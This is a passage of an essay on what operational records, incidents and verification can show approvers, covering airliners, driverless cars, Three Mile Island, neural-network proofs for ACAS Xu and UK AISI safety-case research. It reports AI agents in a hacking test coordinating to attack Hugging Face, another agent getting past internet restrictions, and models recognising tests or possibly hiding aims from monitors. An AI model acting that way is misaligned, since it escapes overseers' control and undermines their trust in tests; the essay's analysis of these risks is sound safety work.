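An approver who can't settle an argument from a company's documents can look at records of products already in use. The approver can use these records to estimate how often a product fails, though that can take an impossible amount of use. The records can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had imagined, and one event may be enough for that.

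### A billion hours

Regulators in America and Europe require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A simple calculation gives this figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years will fly about ten million hours in total. If a hundred different failures could each destroy an aircraft, and the manufacturer wants none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each has to occur less than once in a billion hours.

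One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once per billion hours would take even longer, because the fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without that failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley laboratory, used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies of the system on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli also used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether a company could do better by fixing each mistake it finds and projecting the improvement forward. One program failed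 on 98% of its inputs after programmers removed one mistake, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those mistakes would take about 340,000 years of running.

Testing takes much less time for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month, and testers can simulate an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days of testing. This is why the inspectors at Sizewell B could consider a claim that took 46,000 simulated emergencies to support. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

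In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a program about which we know only that it has run for a certain time without failing. On their assumptions, it has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. After a million hours without failure, the chance of another billion would be about one in a thousand. Nearly all the confidence in a flight control system therefore has to come from other evidence, which is why certifiers of aircraft software ask how the company wrote and checked the program rather than for a measured failure rate.

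### Driverless cars

Car crashes are common enough that counting them looks more promising. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a clean record would fall as the miles added up, and it would reach 5% at

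−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

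The cars would therefore have to be on the road in large numbers before anyone could show that they should be there. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the trade-off for lawmakers. Cars that reach the road early may improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

Ten years later one company is close to the smaller figure. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

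| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | Crashes fewer than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% lower | 87 |

These results are impressive, but they don't complete Kalra and Paddock's test. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. Waymo cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, though neither appears to show bad driving by the car. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Highways News' *San Francisco* called this the first fatal collision in America to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In Tempe, Arizona, a Waymo was slowing to turn and giving way to a pedestrian when it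 and a motorcycle collided, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini defending the calculation on the condition that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo accumulated its miles over several years while changing its software and expanding to more cities. Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace, the company would have to keep its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on a single version.

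An outside check found a smaller but still large benefit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the American car insurers' research institute, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't mention, so the researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They say this method can't continue as the number of reports grows. They also had to leave out every other driverless car company, because no national rule requires companies to disclose their mileage and only Waymo published enough data to calculate a crash rate.

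Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide in advance whether a new version is safe enough. It then uses the record to check whether its method of deciding works. Experience used this way is informative even though the software keeps changing, because it tests the company's judgement.

### Three Mile Island

Some failures hardly show up in a crash rate. In 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but the programmers had evidently not provided for someone being under the car. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus, a month after Waymo had recalled its software over school buses. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, now lists the event among its *Automated Driving Systems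 Investigations*. If a car passes a school bus without hitting a child, the failure would not appear in a table of injuries.

The nuclear industry learned the value of such events after it ignored one. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. The valve sat on the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. As water escaped and the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the tank, so the tank's gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. The operators, who had learned never to let the tank fill completely, turned down the emergency pumps. About twenty minutes later they realised what was happening and shut a backup valve. The reactor had been running at about 9% of full power and was undamaged.

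Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote memos warning that operators at another plant might do the same at full power. They wanted the company to tell its customers to keep the pumps running. The discussion stalled after colleagues worried that this instruction might cause a different problem, and the company did not send it to customers.

Eighteen months after Davis-Besse, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor running near full power. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. They cut back the emergency water, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but the building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material in.

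The long dispute over emergency cooling had focused on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Three Mile Island started with a small leak and a misleading gauge, and the cooling system would have worked if the operators had left it on. After the accident, the Idaho laboratory used LOFT, its test reactor, to study small leaks as well. Experience changed the research question in a way that more work on large breaks would not have.

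Plants already had a duty to report events, and Davis-Besse had reported its event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the regulator had no office whose main job was to compare reports from different plants and notice what they had in common. It set one up in 1979. In the same year, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which began sorting through event reports and sending the important lessons to every plant.

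### The Hugging Face incident

Hundreds of millions of people use frontier AI models, but the companies hold the records of that use, and outsiders mostly learn of a problem when a company or a victim chooses to publish it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to suspend some of its training, shows what the public can learn from such disclosures.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside separate investigations by METR and Redwood Research.

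According to METR, the agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from one another, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. A developer can learn at least two things from this that it could not have learned from a failure rate. First, copies of a model can act together when their designers assume they can't. Clymer had imagined copies persuading one another to turn hostile, though these agents don't seem to have been hostile. Second, safety cases now need evidence that testing is safe. They normally assume it is the safe stage before the risky one, but this incident happened during testing.

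Help Net Security reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume after checking each one. It cut back standing access rights, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and improved its collection of security logs. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

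Most of this is careful security engineering, and OpenAI presumably knew how to do much of it before July. The company also said it would extend its alignment training to more stages, including rewards that discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in tests. That is closer to research, although it isn't clear whether the incident led anyone to solve a problem or only to spend more money on an old one. In September another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, so the repairs were incomplete.

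### Who has to report what

Some frontier developers now have legal duties to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice have between two and fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. These deadlines are strict by the standards of other industries, but the range of events is narrower:

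| Product | What companies must report | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants | Unplanned shutdowns and faults in safety equipment, including ones that hurt nobody | Anyone |
| Driverless cars in America | Crashes above a damage or injury threshold | Anyone, with some details blacked out |
| Frontier models in California | Critical safety incidents | State officials, who will publish an anonymous yearly summary |
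| Frontier models under the EU code | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Davis-Besse hurt nobody and damaged nothing important. An equivalent event in AI might not be reportable in California, where most of the definition of a reportable event depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met that description.

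Secrecy is also a problem, because the people who most needed to hear about Davis-Besse worked for other companies. An AI company can meet its obligation by reporting a strange failure to one government office, while its competitors may go on making the same mistake for months. Some details should be held back, since a full account of an attack could help someone repeat it. The planned industry standards body would write rules for reporting, and it could circulate the lessons without those details, much as the nuclear operators' institute does.

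Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about near misses. Aviation has partly solved this problem for individuals. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and the regulator normally waives the penalty when someone promptly reports an unintentional violation. An AI company that volunteers a near miss has no comparable protection and may be called to testify before Congress.

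The insurers' researchers found that crash reports were of limited use without mileage. Frontier AI has the same gap, since outsiders can't tell whether ten reported incidents came from a million tasks or a trillion. A scheme more like the British record of offshore leaks would be more useful. Each developer could report how many times its monitors caught an agent trying to get round a restriction, and how many tasks they watched. The resulting rate would be imperfect, but an approver could follow it over time and ask about a sudden change.

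### Why a clean record may mean little

If a model completes a billion tasks without a particular failure, its failure rate is below three in a billion with 95% confidence, provided that the same model keeps doing the same kind of work, somebody notices every failure, and failures happen more or less at random. When those conditions hold, frontier AI seems better placed than aviation to measure rare failures, because a popular model could complete a billion tasks quickly, while an airliner fleet would need decades to fly a similar number of hours.

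Models change too often for a record of use to carry over easily, as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra showed. A company could instead follow Waymo and use its record to support its way of deciding whether a model is safe to release. If its last ten safety cases had made specific predictions, and those predictions had held up in use, an approver would have some reason to trust the eleventh. OpenAI might count the cancelled release as a success, since its tests caught the problem in time. But a good record with models that couldn't fool the tests is weak evidence about a model that can.

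Models have also become able to recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues asked frontier models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to take hidden actions against their instructions. One model's rate of hidden actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Stronger models have come out since, and few people expect them to be worse at recognising tests.

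Records of real use avoid part of this problem, because the model is doing real work. Developers can also build tests from real tasks, which makes them harder to recognise. Neither helps much against a model that is waiting for a good opportunity, since it would behave well in ordinary use too. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden aims, and it then completes 10,000 tasks without misbehaving. How much this should reassure them depends on what a model with hidden aims would do. With invented figures:

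| If a model with hidden aims would misbehave | Chance of hidden aims after 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|
| at random, about once in 1,000 tasks | about 0.001% |
| only when an opportunity comes up, about once in ten million tasks | about 20% |
| only with access that nobody has given it yet | 20% |

Only the first kind of model behaves like the programs that Butler and Finelli analysed. Their method treats a system's inputs as a random stream and its mistakes as accidents, but UK AISI's alignment team warned that an advanced model might choose its mistakes. Copies of a model make this worse, because if one decides to fail, the others may do so at the same time, whereas aircraft in a large fleet rarely fail together.

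Outsiders who attack models cause a milder version of the problem. A safeguard may hold for a year, then fail within a week of somebody publishing a way around it, so its past failure rate is weak evidence of how often it will fail next month.

### What incidents are still good for

An incident can still show which questions matter. Davis-Besse would have been nearly useless for estimating how often reactors melt down, but it included almost everything that later happened at Three Mile Island. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack gives no usable estimate of how often agents will break into other companies, but it gives researchers a reason to ask whether copies of a model coordinate when their designers have tried to separate them, and whether a monitor that reads one agent's work would detect it.

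This suits Greenblatt's preference for research that could reveal danger. An incident also helps approvers, because an official who could not have written a general test for alignment could still ask every applicant to show that the July incident wouldn't happen with its agents.

Relying on incidents for evidence means waiting for harm. That is tolerable when failures vary in severity, as with gas leaks and stuck valves, because the minor ones come first. It is less clear that AI failures will follow this pattern. A model that hides its aims well may produce no minor failures, and the failures people do catch will tend to come from models that are worse at hiding. A fall in reported incidents next year could mean that the models have improved or that they have become harder to catch.

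UK AISI's idea of secretly training bad goals into models could help to show whether a drop in caught sabotage reflects better behaviour or a weaker monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, and then catches 19 attempts in a month of ordinary use. If the real attempts resemble the planted ones, about one more got through. A developer that repeated this for every new model could tell the two explanations apart, at least for the kinds of sabotage its testers had thought to plant.

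## How certifiers have handled machine learning in aircraft and cars

Frontier AI lacks most of the five preconditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty of certifying it comes from their absence and how much from machine learning itself. Aviation helps to separate the two because it has slow-changing designs, detailed specifications, experienced certifiers, accident records and long lead times, and for about ten years some engineers have wanted to put neural networks into aircraft. Cars are a weaker comparison because American regulators don't approve them before sale, but learned software already drives some of them on public roads.

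A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. This weakens two kinds of evidence that certifiers rely on. British inspectors wanted every feature of the Sizewell B software traced to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for an individual parameter. Coverage rules such as MC/DC also become almost useless, because a network runs nearly the same few lines of arithmetic on every input. A handful of tests could exercise all the code and leave most of the behaviour unexamined.

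### A table that took up too much memory

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses sensor measurements to advise a drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that there is no conflict with another aircraft. The designers worked out the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware would have enough memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement made of 45 small neural networks that imitate the table and need less than 3 megabytes.

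Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach similar heights (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Each simulation covers only particular points, though, and a network might give strange advice somewhere between them. Katz and colleagues therefore tried to prove statements about whole regions. One of their ten properties, slightly simplified, is:

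```
If    the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
      almost exactly straight ahead,
      and heading almost directly towards the drone,
      with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more
      and the other aircraft at 960 or more,

then  "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.
```

### How the proof works

Each network has 300 nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so it is either on or off. If the states of all the nodes are known, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers can solve quickly. But 300 nodes have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

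An invented network with one input and two nodes shows how to avoid checking them all. Its input x lies between 0 and 3, and its output is

max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 3. The left-hand node is always on, because x is never negative, so only the state of the other node matters. If that node is on, the output is x + 1 − x, which is 1. If it is off, the output is x, which is at most 3. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the output never exceeds 3.

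Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It starts by letting nodes have inconsistent values, then repairs them. After five attempts to repair a node, it considers the node's on and off states separately. Each choice narrows the possible values elsewhere, and choosing states for about 10% of the nodes often settled the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input in the region breaks the property. Otherwise, Reluplex gives the engineers an input that does.

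| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | About 4.6 days |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | About 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | About 2 days |
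| If the heights are very different, the network never advises a sharp turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the heights are very different and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken | About 11 hours |

The broken property revealed an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the designers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks it covered, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The property therefore needed correcting rather than the networks. They also warn that the program's arithmetic involves rounding, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

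### The field that grew around the example

The ACAS Xu networks gave researchers a small public problem with clear answers, and many adopted it. Since 2020 they have held a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 results list thirteen tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The original checks had taken up to several days, and some never finished.

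The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, but the checks on it cover only small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. On a new set of 60 difficult checks of image classifiers, the best tool settled 63%. The competition also has a benchmark for vision transformers, which process images with a design related to that of language models, but its two networks have only about 70,000 parameters each.

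Some of this work was meant for certifiers. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, explaining that the industry needs new methods to get products that use machine learning approved by certification authorities. Seven tools settled all 62 checks on these networks. In 2023, Collins and EASA, the European regulator, published a joint report on using mathematical proof to check machine learning software.

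A certifier would have to trust the verifier too. The verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, but eight tools, including the overall winner, still gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Whether the networks would have avoided collisions

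There is no public record of a certifier approving the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues called them an early prototype, and the industry's official standard for the system, published in December 2020, kept the lookup tables. Certifiers don't appear to have approved a neural network for any function whose failure could destroy an airliner.

The proofs also left out the most important question, which was whether the networks' advice would prevent collisions. Two aircraft approaching each other at the speeds in the example would cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so a network could satisfy that property and still give its warning much too late. In 2022, Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters instead of single pieces of advice. Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once and another aircraft that flew straight,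 they found situations in which the drone collided while following the prototype networks' advice.

This case meets only one half of the definition of productive steering. The methods apply to later designs, such as Collins' networks, and are now much faster, but they haven't supported the approval of the product that inspired them. Certification also influenced the research only indirectly. The memory limit came from certified hardware, and an official at the FAA, the American regulator, commented on the paper, but nobody was withholding approval until the proofs arrived.

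With no one who had to approve the system, researchers could keep choosing properties that were easy to state. An FAA engineer assessing a real application would presumably have asked early on whether the drone hits anything. The field has partly corrected this. A 2026 set of 80 checks covers a network that controls a simplified flying drone, including how the drone moves in response, and two tools settled all of them. But researchers still use ACAS Xu. Two of that year's new benchmarks were variations on it, and in November *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cited the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the method could work on real networks.

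### What aviation certifiers ask for

EASA started with guidance, in concept papers that describe what a company should be ready to show if it wants approval for learned software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, a member of the agency's staff, dates the second issue to March 2024 and shows a third in preparation. The second issue covers software that assists people or works alongside them, but not software that acts without supervision. A company has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent them, and estimate how well the network will perform on data it hasn't seen.

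EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which draw on its second concept paper and are partly meant to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the different areas of aviation. EASA is writing these general rules with little experience of judging applications.

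In the United States, a 2018 law required the FAA to write a research plan for certifying new technologies. The resulting *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* explains that existing software practices don't provide for programs that learn from data. This is an unusually direct case of a certifier setting a research agenda. But progress was slow. An advisory committee recommended work on AI assurance in 2022, and the agency released its roadmap in August 2024 (FAA briefing, 2024).

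The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles more than tests. One is to use existing regulation as far as possible. Another is not to personify AI, which means that the designer, not the software, is responsible for meeting the requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes the distinction between "learned" AI, which stays the same in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warns that learning AI could become less safe as it adapts. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its chief AI adviser, says that assurance for these systems can't rely on traditional methods. Certifiers can therefore keep an existing safety target, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they need different evidence that a system meets it.

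A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, is writing the detailed standard. The committee started in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would have to cover. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the development process at the core of the new standard and compares that process with standards for cars and industrial machinery. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

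That summer, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's own list gave 31 December 2026. In late 2026, the standard was therefore either new or still unpublished. Seven years is about as long as the revision of DO-178B took, and the committee had chosen the easiest part of the problem, models that finish learning before anyone uses them.

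### Making a network behave like an ordinary component

These documents mostly fit machine learning into the existing system by removing the features that cause trouble. The table applies this to a collision-avoidance network:

| Measure | What the company does | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | It stops training before approval and treats any retraining as a design change | A stable design, so evidence stays valid |
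| Limit where it operates | It sets a range for each input, and simple software checks the ranges in flight | A specification that testers can use |
| Surround it with conventional parts | A simpler system takes over when the network is outside its limits or gives doubtful advice | A smaller claim about the network itself |

In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues, including engineers from Airbus, proposed such an arrangement for ACAS Xu. The drone would use the networks where analysis showed that their advice was acceptable and fall back on part of the original table elsewhere. An approver could then accept networks with known faults, because the drone would use the table in the regions where those faults lay. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B worked on the same principle.

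These measures reduce the benefit of using machine learning. Any part of the table kept on board uses memory that the networks were supposed to save. If the simpler system could do everything well enough, the company wouldn't need the network. The measures work best when the network improves performance in ordinary conditions and the simpler system is good enough to keep people alive.

### Driverless cars

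A driverless car can't stay within simple ranges of five numbers, because the developer doesn't know everything it will meet on a road. It can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, a hazard that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, doesn't cover. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The NTSB found that the software's designers hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety driver wasn't watching the road.

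ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers failures of this kind. Engineers sort driving situations into four groups:

| | The car handles it safely | The car handles it dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know about the situation | Confirm this with tests | Change the design or keep the car away from it |
| Engineers don't know about it | No immediate danger | Look for it through simulation, test driving and incident reports |

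The developer aims to shrink both groups of dangerous situations, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. No one can count the unknown ones, so the developer has to infer from the rate of new surprises that few are left. This is easier for a car that stays in one city than for a car that drives anywhere.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the developer has to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no required number of test miles or general pass mark. It is mostly goal-setting, with enough prescription to keep a company from overlooking obvious problems. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, deals with machine learning itself, including training data, the choice and testing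 of the model, monitoring after release, and the argument that connects these to the car's safety requirements. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. Its main claims, in simplified form, are:

```
Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads.

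  1. They are safe when everything is working normally.

  2. They are safe when something breaks.

  3. The company finds safety problems and corrects them.

  4. They are safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.

  5. The company itself is trustworthy.
```

The third and fifth claims are about the company. Including them fits the York group's view that safety comes from decisions made throughout development. It also suits software that changes often, because the company can retest each new version while keeping much of its argument about how it finds and fixes problems. But Aurora published the claims without most of the evidence, so outsiders can see what it thinks it has to prove but can't judge whether it has.

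Aurora itself judged its safety case complete and started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Texas didn't require a permit at the time. Within weeks Paccar, the supplier that made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said a person wasn't needed.

Work on driverless cars has steered research well in at least one respect. Engineers had to describe how a system can fail even when nothing in it breaks, and competing companies now share standards for doing so. The field has made less progress on deciding how safe is safe enough. UL 4600 leaves that decision to the developer, and because the United States has no federal approver to require a particular figure, each company can defend its own.

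### What carries over to a model with no fixed task

AI companies can also freeze a general-purpose model by leaving its parameters unchanged after release. But the model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, documents and tools it receives, which may change every day. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can change its behaviour while its parameters stay the same. It is unclear whether such an agent counts as learned or learning software under the FAA's distinction.

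Limiting the inputs is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about every possible input is feasible only if those inputs have a compact formal description. Inputs defined by five ranges of numbers meet this condition, but the set of all texts up to a certain length does not, because the number of texts grows exponentially with the length. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just 20 pieces.

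Researchers have proved narrower things about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified the behaviour of individual attention layers, the parts that determine which words influence one another, in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Those results hold for small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning that they shouldn't confirm a false claim but may fail to confirm a true one. Faster verifiers wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that nobody has turned "the model doesn't deceive its users" into a condition on the network's outputs. The proofs about ACAS Xu failed to catch collisions, even though collisions are far easier to define than deception.

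Of aviation's methods, backing up a network with conventional components carries over best to frontier AI. A company can put an agent behind a gateway that blocks dangerous requests, or have a person approve important actions. Aviation's version assumes that the network isn't looking for gaps in its backup, which is reasonable for a network that has five inputs and no information about the backup. But a capable model with bad goals might read about its monitor or work out what the monitor checks.

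The aviation approach therefore applies to some uses of a general-purpose model more than to the model itself. Suppose an airline uses one to sort maintenance reports into twenty categories, and a mechanic checks every report that the model marks as minor. The airline can keep the same version for years, restrict it to reports in a standard form, discard any output that isn't one of the categories, and measure the error rate on old reports. An aviation certifier could probably assess this use with methods close to those now in draft. The approval would cover only the sorting of reports, and the model's developer could still sell it to other customers as an agent with internet access.

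## What the demand for safety cases has changed in frontier AI so far

No outsider has to approve a frontier AI agent before a company sells it. Since 2024, the demand for frontier AI safety cases has come mainly from UK AISI, which funds research but can't block a release, and from the AI companies themselves. This demand has changed what some researchers and engineers work on, but few of the results have been used in a safety decision.

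### Grants that followed the sketches

AISI's researchers tried writing safety cases on several subjects, including debate. In November 2024 they published a template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sketched a safety case arguing that restrictions and monitoring would keep an agent from doing harm even if it were hostile. The debate sketch followed that May.

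AISI funds outside researchers through two schemes. According to AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. It covers misuse and AI control as well as alignment. The Alignment Project's first round totalled over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. That total is roughly seven times what HSE and ten oil and gas companies agreed to spend on the Spadeadam explosion tests, without adjusting for thirty years of inflation.

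AISI says that new alignment methods must, between them, solve three problems. Each one resembles a gap in the debate sketch:

| Problem that AISI wants researchers to solve | Gap in the debate sketch |
|---|---|
| How to reward good behaviour that people can't judge efficiently | Whether debate leads biased human judges to the right answer |
| How to make sure that errors left over from training don't combine to defeat people's intentions | A model that chooses where to make its mistakes |
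| How to get a model's best performance when people need its help to supervise AI | Exploration hacking |

The sketch and the funding plans match closely, but Irving had worked on debate since 2018, so both may reflect what the institute already believed. The total also doesn't show how many of the 60 projects answer a question found by sketching a safety case. So far there is no public record of a company or regulator relying on the result of an AISI grant in a safety decision.

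### A theorem about arguments too complex to refute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published in June 2025 by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes an answer to one of the gaps, the obfuscated arguments that Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a hundred steps, all of which must be true. One step is false, and neither debater can tell which. In older versions of debate, the opponent had to point to the false step, and a guess would be wrong 99 times out of 100. In the new version, the opponent can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Even if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, which is too low to establish the answer. The dishonest debater could still win by picking out a wrong estimate, but it doesn't know where the flaw is, so it has no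 way to choose.

The theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable. Suppose an honest prover makes an argument that needs all hundred of its steps to be true, and they are. The estimator could still give each step 99%, and the prover would gain almost nothing by showing that one of them deserved 100%. The true answer would therefore end up at 37%. The same errors would barely affect an argument that needed only a majority of its steps to be true, which is the kind the theorem covers.

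It also assumes that people can judge the smallest claims correctly, and it describes debaters who play well, though training may not produce such debaters. The exponential-time algorithm on AISI's list of problems is another limitation.

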